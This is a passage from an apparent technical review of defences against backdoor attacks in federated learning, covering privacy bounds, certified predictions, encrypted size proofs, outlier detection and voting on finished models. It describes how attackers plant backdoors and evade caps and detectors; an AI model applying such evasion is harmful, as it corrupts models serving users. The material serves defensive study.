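This is an excellent guarantee against an attacker who controls one device, because the backdoor remains extremely unlikely whatever the attacker does in each round. It is still somewhat useful against eight devices if the backdoor was very unlikely to begin with. With fourteen, the upper bound on the backdoor's probability exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits that probability.

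At Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling, an attacker on Gboard would have 100,000 phones. Limiting the factor to 2.7 for a group of that size would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001. At the highest $\varepsilon$ that Google has published for Gboard, the formula would allow even a single phone to raise the probability of a backdoor from one in a million to more than half. For the text-selection models that Hartmann and Kairouz describe, $\varepsilon$ is in the hundreds, so the formula gives no useful limit on even a single phone.

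An attack can fail even when the bound is too weak to rule it out. The clipping and noise still hinder the attacker, and may well stop a small group in practice, as they did with the digits. But without a useful bound, the developer is again relying on experiments.

### Certified predictions

Researchers have tried to turn these bounds into certificates. A certificate is a proof that the model would have given the same answer to a particular input no matter what a given number of attackers did during training. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the answer is correct and has a certificate.

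Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derived certificates from differential privacy at the level of users. Noisy training gives a somewhat different model each time, so they worked with average confidence across many training runs. Let $p_A$ be the average confidence in the top answer and $p_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up. A group of $k$ attackers can lower the first by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and raise the second by the same factor. Leaving out $\delta$ again, the top answer is safe as long as

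$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

If the model is 99% confident in one answer and 1% in the other, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a limit of 2.3 attackers, so the answer is safe against two. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would raise the limit to 23 if the confidence stayed the same. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence. If confidence fell to 60% against 40%, the limit would be back at about 2. More privacy therefore raises the limit up to a point, then lowers it.

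In one simulation, 200 users trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The best value of $\varepsilon$ was about 0.63, where the model was 97% accurate and the strongest certificates covered about four attackers, or 2% of the users. When the users' data differed more, the certificates covered fewer attackers. Telling 0 from 1 is one of the easiest image recognition tasks, and the best values of $\varepsilon$ for photos and Twitter posts were lower, between about 0.15 and 0.22. The theorem holds for any input, including one that contains a trigger, but the published figures come from ordinary test images.

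The certificates also require training many models. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 for each setting to estimate average confidence. They point out that each model uses the private data again, so the total privacy loss, by the standard accounting, is 1,000 times that of a single model. A developer who released one model would keep the privacy guarantee but would have little basis for the certificates.

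Part of the weakness comes from the formula for groups, which uses only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to describe the noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the full curve of possible pairs, meaning the smallest $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, and treats added and removed training examples separately. The resulting certificates are provably stronger, and they cover changes to the training data together with a small change to the input when someone uses the model, such as a faint trigger pattern in an image. However, the experiments use small images and ordinary centralised training, and the certificates count altered examples instead of devices. A phone can hold many examples, and an attacker who controls its software doesn't need to alter examples at all. The method also still requires training many models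 and can reduce accuracy.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes another approach that needs only the sum of the updates. In each round, the server clips the combined model and adds noise to it. When someone uses the finished model, 1,000 noisy copies of it vote on the answer. The certificate covers attackers who all act in the same round and use backdoor patterns of limited size. The proof requires a convex training objective, roughly one where any local minimum is also the overall minimum, so the tests used logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. The strength of the certificate also depends on how much the attackers enlarged their updates, which a server that receives only the sum can't measure.

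Voting can limit each device's influence without clipping or noise. The developer splits the devices into separate groups, trains one model per group and uses the most common answer. One malicious device can then corrupt only one model. If 17 of 20 models give the right answer and 3 agree on a wrong one, the right answer would still win 11 to 9 even if one attacker in each of six groups switched that group's vote to the wrong answer.

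*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 participants, each with only two kinds of image, and trained 20 models. On handwritten digits, its method kept certified accuracy above 80% with five attackers, while FLCert, an older method that assigns participants to groups at random, did so with only two. The certified accuracy of a single shared model with no such protection fell to almost zero with one attacker. CARVY-FL improves on FLCert by mixing participants with different data in each group, which requires the server to look at an update from every participant. Random assignment doesn't require this, so a developer could in principle run secure aggregation inside each group, although a sum over the five or so phones in these groups wouldn't hide much.

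Voting fails once attackers hold about half of the groups, however many honest devices there are. To withstand 100,000 attackers in the worst case, a developer would need more than 200,000 models, and a phone would have to query all of them to suggest a word. Certified methods were also less accurate when Shejwalkar and colleagues compared defences on photos. CRFL scored 64.1% and an earlier voting method 74.2%, against 86.6% with a simple cap on updates. The cap has no proof of robustness, but the proofs for certified methods cover only a handful of attackers on small tasks.

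### Who applies the cap

A limit on each update works only if something enforces it on the attacker's update. A server that receives each update can clip it to the limit itself, and Xie and colleagues (2022) assume a trusted server that does so. Under secure aggregation, each device has to clip its own update before masking it, as in the system that Hartmann and Kairouz describe, and the server does not verify the clipping. An attacker who has broken into the device's software can skip that step and submit an oversized update.

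Secure aggregation restricts the numbers a phone can send, but not enough. In Google's system, 12 bits per weight were sufficient, which allows 4,096 values. That range has to hold the total for the whole group, and one phone can use all of it.

Hartmann and Kairouz state their privacy guarantee for an honest-but-curious server. It protects people whose phones clip their updates and add noise, and one stranger's phone that misbehaves does little to weaken it. To defend against backdoors, the same $\varepsilon$ would have to limit the misbehaving phone's influence, which it can't do if that phone never clipped its update. Even a very small $\varepsilon$ therefore gives no guarantee against attackers who control their phones' software, unless something enforces the clipping.

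The server could clip the total instead, as CRFL does with the combined model. This is much weaker than clipping each update, because honest updates partly cancel out. Suppose 100 honest updates each have size 1 and are at right angles, which is close to what Charles and colleagues measured for next-word prediction. Their average has size 0.1. If the server caps the average at 0.1 to leave room for honest training, an attacker who sends one oversized update can move the model by almost 0.1, about ten times what capping each update at 1 would permit. The honest phones then contribute almost nothing to that round.

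A cap that each phone applies to its own update works against attackers who can only poison the phone's data, because the phone still runs the developer's code, which clips the update whatever the data looks like. Xie and colleagues (2022) rely on this when they certify models against poisoned examples instead of malicious users. They assume that even an attacker's phone follows the training protocol, and consider this realistic because phones often run a program that the developer has fixed in advance. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that such attackers could reach ten times as many devices as attackers who control the phone's code. A self-applied cap may therefore stop the more common kind of attacker but not the more capable kind.

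Against the more capable attacker, Sun and colleagues suggested that each phone could send a range proof, a cryptographic proof that a hidden value lies within a limit. In 2019, they considered it an open research problem to make such proofs efficient enough.

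## The case for checking updates while they stay encrypted

Since 2019, cryptographers have built and timed several systems that use proofs of size. These proofs let a server cap the size of a phone's update without seeing it, even if an attacker controls the phone. Other researchers have tried to restore the outlier detection that secure aggregation rules out, either by computing on hidden updates or by letting the server see totals for small groups of phones.

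### Proving that a hidden update is small

A proof of size starts from a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The phone computes a number from its secret value and a random number, and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the secret value from it, and the phone can't later pretend that it committed to a different value. For a secret value $w$ and a random number $r$, one common kind of commitment is

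$$\mathrm{Com}(w, r) = g^{w} h^{r}$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element to a power, but practically impossible to work back from the result to a large power. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them:

$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, used this property to add a size check to secure aggregation. One aggregation works like this:

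1. The phones agree on masks as usual, so that the server can later recover the total of the masks but no single mask.
2. Each phone commits to every number in its update, using its masks as the random numbers.
3. Each phone attaches a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that a hidden value has a stated property, revealing nothing else about it) that its update is within the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs, multiplies the commitments together and divides out the total mask, which leaves $g$ raised to the sum of the updates.

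The server can't recover an exponent in general, but the sum lies in a small enough range that it can find the sum by searching. Each phone also sends $g^{r}$, and the server uses these values to check that the masks add up to the total it recovered. Otherwise a phone could commit to a harmless update and then distort the sum by misreporting its mask.

The limit can apply to each number separately or, as in ordinary clipping, to the overall size of the update. To limit the overall size, the phone also commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares add up to less than the square of the cap. But the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so an update that is too large could pass. On a clock with 101 hours, for example, the squares of an update made up of 10 and 1 add up to 101, which counts as 0. The phone must therefore also prove that each number is too small for the sum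 of the squares to wrap.

RoFL also offers a way to choose the cap. Each phone reports the size of its update, and in the experiments the server set the cap at 1.5 times the median of the reports. The server doesn't have to verify the reports, since the median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half of the phones report false sizes. As honest updates get smaller during training, the cap shrinks too. The server does learn how large each phone's update was, which Lycklama and colleagues consider only a marginal loss of privacy.

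The proofs take a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 numbers with a cap on overall size, a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors took 157 seconds to create one phone's proof, and a machine with two took 514 seconds. The phone would upload 75 MB, about 72 times the size of the bare update, and the server would take around 20 seconds to check it. Lycklama and colleagues point out that 75 MB is no more than a few minutes of compressed HD video. Their combination of encryption and proof system was the fastest of four in a smaller test with 8,192 numbers, taking 5.5 seconds while the others took between three and a half minutes and nearly five hours.

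Spot checks greatly reduce the computation needed to enforce the limit on individual numbers. The server waits until the phone has committed to its whole update, then chooses at random which numbers the phone must prove. Lycklama and colleagues assume, with support from experiments, that a malicious update would have at least 0.5% of its numbers over the limit. If so, about 3,700 random checks would fail to catch any of them less than once in a hundred million times, however large the model. Spot checks cut the proving time for the 262,000 numbers from 154 seconds to 9.

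Spot checks don't work for overall size, because a single unchecked number could make the sum of squares wrap around to a small value. Lycklama and colleagues compressed the updates instead. For an image model with 273,000 weights, a training round with plain secure aggregation took 21 seconds. They estimated that a round with full proofs would take 37 minutes. Compressing each update to 40,000 numbers reduced that to three and a half minutes. Accuracy was 86% without proofs, 85% with them and 82% after compression.

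### Removing a cheat without stopping the round

When a proof fails, the server can tell which phone sent it. This restores some of the traceability that Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought secure aggregation had destroyed, though only for updates that break the size limit.

Removing the offending phone's contribution is harder, because in ordinary secure aggregation its masks cancel against those of other phones. In RoFL, the server can discard an update whose proof fails, but if the masks don't cancel, it abandons the round and tries again with different phones. A few phones that kept misreporting their masks could stall training indefinitely.

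*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025, since revised) compares the main systems on this point. A round in the table is one exchange of messages between the server and the phones, and a single aggregation takes several rounds.

| System | What the server can check | Rounds per aggregation | Can finish despite a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL (2021) | Size | 6 | No |
| EIFFeL (2022) | Any condition | 4 | Yes |
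| ACORN-detect (2023) | Size | 7 | No |
| ACORN-robust (2023) | Size | 6, plus a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of phones | Yes |
| Armadillo (2025) | Size | 3 | Yes |

EIFFeL, by Chowdhury and colleagues, is the most flexible because it can check whatever condition the developer chooses. Each phone splits its update into pieces and distributes them to all the other phones, which check the condition jointly. However, each phone's work grows with the length of the update times the square of the number of phones, so ten times as many phones means a hundred times as much work for each. Ma and colleagues consider this infeasible on mobile devices.

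ACORN, by Bell, Gascón and colleagues, comes in two versions. ACORN-detect has much smaller proofs than RoFL, but the server still has to abort when it detects cheating. Ma and colleagues found that it could fail even when every phone was honest if some dropped out at the wrong moment, and fixing this took an additional round. ACORN-robust identifies cheating phones over several rounds and removes their contributions. To do so, the server recovers all of an accused phone's masks, which lets it read the phone's update, so a dishonest server could read an honest phone's update by falsely accusing it of cheating.

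In Armadillo, each phone encrypts its update with its own short key instead of using shared masks. A committee of other phones helps the server recover the total of the keys but no individual key. Suppose the updates are 5, −2 and 4, as in the earlier masking example, and the keys are 30, 50 and 20. The phones send 35, 48 and 24, which add up to 107. The keys total 100, so the updates total 7. If the second phone cheats, the server drops its 48 and the committee leaves out its key, which gives 59 − 50 = 9, the correct total for the other two phones. In the real system, a key of 256 numbers protects an update of thousands of numbers, and the encryption adds small random errors, which the server removes by rounding.

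The three rounds are:

1. Every phone sends its encrypted update with commitments and proofs. It also splits its key into pieces and encrypts one piece for each committee member.
2. The server removes phones whose proofs fail and forwards the remaining pieces. A committee member whose piece doesn't match the phone's commitment complains, and must prove that the complaint is genuine, so that a malicious member can't frame an honest phone.
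3. The server tells the committee which phones remain. Each member adds up the pieces from those phones and returns the total. From these totals, the server rebuilds the sum of the keys, correcting a limited number of false answers.

The proof of size relies on an old theorem that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. To prove that its update $\Delta_k$ is within a cap $C$, the phone finds four whole numbers that satisfy

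$$C^2 = \lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

and proves the equality without revealing any of the numbers. With a cap of 5, an update made up of 3 and 2 leaves 25 − 13 = 12, which is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1. An update made up of 4 and 4 would leave −7, and squares can't add up to a negative number. As in RoFL, the phone must also prove that nothing wraps around.

Reducing the number of rounds saves more time than one might expect. In each round, the server waits for a fixed period and treats late phones as dropouts. A protocol with more rounds accumulates more dropouts, so the server has to wait longer in each round to stay within the number it can tolerate. Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 phones with a tolerance of 10%. Armadillo needed three waits of 12 seconds, while ACORN-robust needed between 9 and 13 waits of 22.5 to 25.5 seconds, depending on how many phones were malicious.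 Including computation, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341. (Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so they estimated its costs by counting and timing its operations.)

Each phone's share of the work took 1.1 seconds for an update of about 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for one of about 16,000, on one thread of an Apple M4 chip. The uploads were 166 KB and 660 KB, respectively. These are small models, and Ma and colleagues exclude large language models because they consider federated training of them generally impractical.

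Armadillo protects privacy only if the server is honest-but-curious. A malicious server could pair an honest phone's encrypted piece with the wrong commitment, provoking a complaint that reveals the piece. Ma and colleagues argue that this weakness is hard to avoid because the usual way to prove privacy against a malicious server requires changing a random value after the phone has used it, which a commitment is designed to prevent. They add that RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy against malicious servers, but neither has a formal proof that covers the size checks.

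The main tests also assume that at most 5% of phones are corrupt and at most 5% drop out, with a committee of 512. If both figures rise to 10%, the committee must grow to 832. The 5% limit on corrupt phones is 500 times the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could practically break into, so it seems safe as long as the developer can keep out fake devices.

A more awkward requirement is for every phone to have a registered key and a fixed identity, partly so that one phone can't reuse another's proof. Google designed its 2019 system not to link contributions to users, and the privacy gain that Talwar and colleagues calculated depends on concealing who took part. A developer who wants to know which phone cheated has to give up some of the users' anonymity.

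Checks on hidden updates can run faster when two servers split the work, as in the Apple researchers' design. Lycklama and colleagues chose a single server anyway, as did Ma and colleagues, because two servers protect users only if the operators don't collude. Lycklama and colleagues talked to companies and report that organisations have struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit as one of the operators.

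### Comparing hidden updates with one another

A proof of size does not distinguish between updates that are within the cap. Outlier detectors identify updates that differ from the rest, but this requires multiplication and comparison. Both are much harder than addition when the values are hidden.

In the earlier two-server example, the phones split 5 into 12 and −7, and −2 into 3 and −5. Each server can add its own parts, but multiplying the two values requires calculating (12 − 7) × (3 − 5), which includes terms such as 12 × (−5) that neither server can calculate alone. The servers therefore have to exchange disguised messages for every multiplication.

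Comparing two values is harder still. An ordinary program can start with the leading digits and stop as soon as they differ, but with hidden values, stopping early would show an observer where they differ. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that such a computation must therefore always run every step of the worst case, so even one comparison takes a relatively large amount of computation and sorting takes much more. Fractions add further computation, so these systems usually convert everything to whole numbers.

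Finding the median of 100 phones' values for one weight by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. A keyboard model with 1.4 million weights would need almost 7 billion comparisons in each round of training. Better sorting methods need fewer, but the sorting still has to be repeated for every weight.

BREA reduces the work by comparing whole updates. As Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) describe it in *FedGT*, the phones secret-share their updates so that the server obtains the distance between every pair. The server then runs multi-Krum, which works like Krum but keeps several updates instead of one, and aggregates only those. It can compare the distances with little computation because it has them in the clear. However, it receives 4,950 distances for 100 phones instead of a single sum, and Xhemrishi and colleagues say it is unclear how much else these reveal. At a minimum,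 if the server knows one update, it can closely estimate any other that is very near it.

ShieldFL uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted values, to evaluate updates by cosine similarity. Bendoukha and colleagues' 2026 filter also works on encrypted updates. RFA needs fewer computing resources. It uses only secure sums to approximate the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. According to Xhemrishi and colleagues, RFA can't identify malicious participants and does worse than other robust methods when data varies across participants.

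Even if these calculations added no overhead, the detectors would still reject many honest updates, because encrypting an unusual update doesn't make it better evidence of malice. FedMAST rejected many honest updates even with full access to them.

Lesaignoux and colleagues give outsiders a way to check that the server applied a published outlier rule correctly. Each participant scales its update to a standard size, sends it to the server and publishes cryptographic commitments to it. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction $\bar{w}$, and keeps update $w_i$ only if its cosine similarity to $\bar{w}$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. It then averages the remaining updates and publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it followed every step.

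They chose this rule because it is relatively easy to prove. It needs no sorting, and each update faces the same fixed threshold. Cosine similarity normally involves division and square roots, but for a positive threshold the test is equivalent to

$$\langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle^2 \;\ge\; \tau^2\,\lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2\,\lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

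which needs only multiplication and two comparisons. The proofs don't reveal which participants the server excluded, or how many, so they don't tell an attacker how close an update came to passing.

Across three datasets, six attacks and several proportions of malicious participants, the rule reduced accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a median, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for the same team's earlier method, which is impractical to prove. Each test had only 20 or 30 participants, and the published measures, overall accuracy and the share of participants correctly classified, don't show how well the rule stops backdoors. Creating and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs filled hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues think this is acceptable for hospitals that spend much longer collecting scans.

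The rule would need a much lower threshold for keyboards. If 50 updates are equal in size and at right angles to each other, roughly as Charles and colleagues measured for next-word prediction, each has a cosine similarity of 0.14 to their sum. The threshold of 0.903 that Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their timing tests would exclude all 50.

The method's main drawback for private updates is that the server receives every update unencrypted. Lesaignoux and colleagues do not cover secure aggregation, though they expect some of their techniques could carry over. An outside reviewer could use the method to hold a developer to its stated rule, but users would still have to let that developer see their updates.

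### Inspecting the totals of small groups

A server can also look for attackers in the totals for small groups of phones, and leave out any group whose total looks suspicious. Google's 2019 system already exposed totals for groups of a few hundred phones.

Smaller groups make an attacker easier to spot. Suppose honest updates have size 1 and are at right angles to each other. The total for 16 phones then has size 4, and the total for 900 has size 30. If one phone in each group sends an update of size 10, the smaller group's total grows to about 10.7, while the larger group's grows only to about 31.6. An investigator also has only 16 phones to consider in a suspicious group of 16, rather than 900.

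However, a total for 16 phones hides each person less well and weakens distributed differential privacy. In the earlier example, where 400 phones share the work of adding noise, the total for 16 of them contains only a fifth of the noise it needs. To give every group of 16 the full amount, each phone would have to add five times as much noise, and the shared model would also contain five times as much. The problem grows over many rounds because a server can combine different totals that include the same phone. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that a server can infer private data this way unless it chooses the participants for each round carefully.

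*SAFELearning* (2021) tries to get useful information from small groups of phones without revealing their full totals. It randomly assigns phones to groups in each round and hides the assignments from both the phones and the server. The server therefore can't put one honest phone in a group of colluding phones, and attackers can't spread themselves evenly across groups to make all the totals look alike.

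The server then sees only the leading digits of each group's total. If the totals for one weight were 3.12, 2.87, 3.40 and 19.65, it might see 3, 2, 3 and 19, which is enough to single out the last group. *SAFELearning* limits the number of digits so that they reveal no more than the finished shared model would. In tests on small photos, it reduced the backdoor success rate to zero in most cases where attackers were a fairly small share of participants. Smaller groups also reduce computation because phones exchange secrets only within their own group.

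This method depends on attackers enlarging their updates, which *SAFELearning* argues they must do even when they attack over many rounds. A malicious update of size 1 would leave the total at 4 or 30, the same as if the phone were honest. Comparing the sizes of group totals therefore mainly catches attacks that a cap would already limit. It might still suit a developer for whom proofs of size are too demanding. The method can exclude a suspicious group but can't identify the phone responsible, and it relies on a trusted third party to keep out fake participants.

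Xhemrishi and colleagues identify individual attackers by testing overlapping groups, an idea from medical testing, where laboratories save effort by pooling samples. For example, if nine hospitals are arranged in a three-by-three grid, the server sees the total of the updates in each row and each column and tests those six totals for signs of an attack. If one hospital is malicious, the tests should flag its row and its column, which meet only at that hospital. If two malicious hospitals are in different rows and columns, the tests flag two rows and two columns, which meet at four hospitals, so the server can't be sure which two are responsible.

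Overlapping groups can also reveal more than intended. If the server sees the total for hospitals 1, 2 and 3 and the total for hospitals 1 and 2, it can subtract the second from the first to get hospital 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that privacy depends on the smallest number of participants whose combined update the server can isolate by combining totals. For the grid, that number is three, so each hospital has the same protection as in a secure aggregation with only three participants.

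The tests on group totals also produce errors. Xhemrishi and colleagues offer one version that produces fewer false alarms and another that misses fewer attackers. After either version flags participants, the server reruns secure aggregation without them. In several of their experiments, the method outperformed both RFA and multi-Krum.

The method is designed for up to 50 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, whose data was corrupted before training began. In that setting, the same participants return every round, and a flagged hospital can check its own records. A phone, however, may take part once and then not again for weeks, attackers may control its software, and nobody can ask its owner to search old messages for planted examples.

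### What the checks would cost for a language model

Adapters make proofs of size more practical because the phone has to prove something about only the added weights. In a small language model with 24 layers and 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, a rank-4 adapter on two matrices per layer has about 393,000 numbers. By comparison, the keyboard model Google described in 2019 has 1.4 million, and the adapter Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 has about 18 million.

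The following table scales up the published figures in proportion to update length. The RoFL figures are for a cap on overall size on the two-processor machine, without compression. The Armadillo figures rely on the same rate of growth continuing well beyond the roughly 16,000 numbers in its longest test. They are also for a faster chip, so the two systems are not directly comparable.

| Update | Numbers to prove | RoFL: proving time and upload | Armadillo: computing time and upload |
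|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a small language model | 393,000 | 13 minutes, 110 MB | 6 minutes, 13 MB |
| Google's 2019 keyboard model | 1.4 million | 46 minutes, 400 MB | 22 minutes, 45 MB |
| GPT-3 adapter | 18 million | 10 hours, 5 GB | nearly 5 hours, 580 MB |

This overhead applies to every training round a phone joins. A phone that is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi could probably spare ten minutes for the smallest adapter, provided it has enough memory. On the server side, checking 300 updates to that adapter at RoFL's rate would take one 16-processor machine about two and a half hours, although a developer could spread the work over many machines. Armadillo's server needs well under a second for each update of that length. Proofs for the GPT-3 adapter would take hours in each round, and a phone couldn't run that model anyway.

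A cap on an adapter update also limits changes to the model less directly than a cap on ordinary weights. The adapter changes the model through the product $BA$, so the effect of a change to $B$ depends on how large $A$ is. If the numbers in $A$ grow tenfold during training, the same change to $B$ moves the model ten times as far. A developer would have to account for this when setting the cap.

Ma and colleagues call size caps a pragmatic first line of defence against many straightforward attacks, but acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can evade them. Lycklama and colleagues found that some backdoors survive a properly enforced cap if an attacker takes part often enough. A proof of size shows that the hidden numbers are small, but not that they came from honest training on the owner's data, so a malicious phone can still submit any false value within the permitted range.

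## The case for testing the finished model instead

An attacker who gets past every check on updates harms nobody until the backdoored model reaches users. Even with secure aggregation, the developer has the combined model and can run any test on it before release. If the model fails, the developer can discard it without knowing who tampered with it.

The hard part is choosing test examples. The most realistic ones are on people's phones, so researchers have looked for ways to test models there.

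### Letting participants vote on each new model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed that participants judge each new shared model on their own private data and vote on whether to keep it. In their main tests, a round worked like this:

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model, with secure aggregation if the developer uses it.
2. The server sends ten randomly chosen participants the candidate and the last 21 models that passed.
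3. Each participant runs all of these models on its own labelled examples and records how the errors changed from one model to the next.
4. A participant votes to reject the candidate if the latest change is out of line with the earlier ones.
5. If at least five participants vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and goes back to the previous model.

Participants count errors separately for each class, such as cars or birds. Let $e_y(f)$ be the share of a participant's examples that belong to class $y$ and that model $f$ gets wrong, and let $a_y(f)$ be the share that $f$ wrongly assigns to $y$. When the shared model changes from $f$ to $f'$, the participant computes

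$$e_y(f) - e_y(f') \quad\text{and}\quad a_y(f) - a_y(f')$$

for every class. Ten classes give 20 numbers, which the participant treats as one point in a 20-dimensional space. Honest training improves a mature model slowly, so its points form a cluster. To decide whether the newest point belongs, the participant compares its distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. It votes to reject if the newest point is more isolated than recent accepted ones were on average.

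The method relies on backdoors having side effects. A model that has learned to mislabel certain photos of cars may also become slightly worse at recognizing ordinary cars. An attacker can check for such side effects on their own data, but not on data that other people hold.

Andreina and colleagues simulated 100 participants with small photos and 3,550 with handwriting, and had one attacker try model replacement on a shared model that was already accurate. The voters caught every attack in the main comparison, and rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds on photos and none on handwriting. A server that tested each model on its own small dataset also caught the attacks, but it rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds on photos. The voters' error rate is tolerable, since at 3% a keyboard model that trains for 3,000 rounds would lose about 90 of them.

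A second attacker knew about the defence and submitted only updates that passed the test on the attacker's own data. The voters still caught all of these attacks in two of three configurations and missed 11% in the third.

The results are sensitive to how many earlier models the voters receive. With about 10 instead of about 20, the voters missed every attack on handwriting, and with about 30 they missed up to 60% of the attacks on photos. The handwriting attack was also fairly crude, because it made the model mislabel an entire class. Keyboards would be harder than either task, because if every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary is a class, a phone will have few or no examples of most classes.

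Voters can lie, either to protect a backdoored model or to block honest ones. In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues observed, half of the honest voters misjudged a backdoored model. They estimate that a group of ten could then tolerate three liars. The seven honest voters would cast three or four votes against a bad model, and the liars could cast at most three against a good one. This thin margin doesn't allow for honest voters who reject a good model by mistake, and the threshold of five votes would be too high to reject a bad one.

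On phones, random selection would provide most of the protection. If attackers control 0.01% of phones, the upper limit given by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a group of ten will include at least one of them in about one round in a thousand. An attacker needs only one phone to submit a bad update, but would need several in the same group to win the vote.

The downloads are large. Twenty models of 10 MB each come to 200 MB per voter, though Andreina and colleagues think compression could reduce this to about 20 MB. Participants in their photo experiment took part about every ten rounds and needed only the models they had missed. A phone in a fleet of millions would rarely take part twice so close together, so it would usually have to download all twenty models.

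### What later tests found

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (*CrowdGuard*, 2022) tested BaFFLe against an attacker who trained the malicious update to resemble honest ones. The backdoor still worked 80% of the time. They used a less mature model than Andreina and colleagues used in their main tests, which may have put BaFFLe at a disadvantage. But they also object to BaFFLe's basic assumption, because a competent attacker will try to leave ordinary predictions unchanged.

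Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with five datasets in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*. BaFFLe reduced the backdoor success rate by about 25 percentage points on average but left it above 45%. Four of the ten participants in that comparison were malicious, one more than Andreina and colleagues' estimate allows. BaFFLe detected attacks better on text, where the backdoor happened to disturb ordinary predictions, than on images, where it mostly didn't.

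Both teams built better detectors, but these detectors examine each participant's model separately. In CrowdGuard, participants run one another's models inside enclaves and look for unusual activity in the intermediate layers. Rieger and colleagues reason that an attacker can keep a model's ordinary answers the same but can't avoid changing some of the computation behind them. In nearly all tests, CrowdGuard identified every malicious model and rejected no benign ones, even when almost half of the participants were malicious. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds. They designed it mainly for small groups of institutions, such as hospitals, where it is practical to send every participant's model to all the others.

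Zhang and colleagues' detector runs on a server with access to every model and some clean test data. FedMAST and the detector in *Coward* also need access to each submitted model. *AntiFLipper* (2025) collects reports from participants, as BaFFLe does, but its server also receives their individual models, and the method isn't designed to stop backdoors. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives noise added to the shared model as its example of a defence that acts after aggregation. The noise weakens a backdoor but doesn't detect it. Detection has improved since BaFFLe, but largely by dropping the restriction that made BaFFLe compatible with secure aggregation.

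### Measuring a model without seeing what users do

A developer can also collect data from phones on how well a model works in use. Simple statistics, such as how often people accept a suggestion, reveal little about why a model failed. In October 2025, Google announced a system for answering questions about the content itself. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its first use, in the Recorder app on Pixel phones, which transcribes and summarises speech.

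If a phone's owner has turned on a sharing setting, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them with a list of the programs allowed to process them. Each program runs in an enclave, and the phone checks a transparency log before it uploads anything. Inside the enclave, a language model with 4 billion weights reads one transcript at a time and answers a question the developer wrote, such as what the topic is or whether the user is frustrated. Another program counts the answers, adds noise to the counts and releases only the result.

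The developer can change the question at any time, because the privacy guarantee comes from the counting step and doesn't depend on the language model's answers. The language model can also grade another model's work, for example by checking whether the phone's summary of a recording is accurate. A safety reviewer could ask how often summaries contain claims that nobody made in the recording, and get an answer based on real recordings without anyone reading them.

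Lagzdin and Ramage give $\varepsilon = 1$ for each user, but Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the system protects each upload separately. The guarantee therefore covers a user over a given period only if the developer schedules uploads so that each user sends just one in that time. Cheu and colleagues were working on a version that would group a user's uploads before counting them.

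In May 2026, Google announced a second system that relies less on the enclave. The system, described in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), combines an enclave with a new form of secure aggregation, so that individual reports stay encrypted even inside the enclave. A phone sends one message and can then disconnect, whereas earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several exchanges with the server. Small committees of other phones help decrypt the noised total. Gascón and Raykova had also worked on *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), a protocol in which contributors send just one message. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WillowFold*, point out that Willow depends on a committee to verify that the server added everything up correctly.

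Google plans to use the new system for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device safety features, including classifiers that warn people about unwanted content. Phones will report only metadata to help engineers learn how often the alerts are correct and which threats the classifiers detect. Gascón and Raykova list other uses for totals, such as checking whether a translation model handles new slang poorly in one region, or whether an image classifier is less accurate in lighting common in some places.

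The extra protection limits what a reviewer can ask. In the 2025 system, a language model can read the transcripts because the enclave decrypts them. The 2026 system only adds up numbers that the phones have already computed, so the phone has to detect a failure. This is a particular problem for safety classifiers, because if a backdoor makes a classifier ignore certain content, the phone raises no alert and may have nothing to report.

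### Why rare failures disappear

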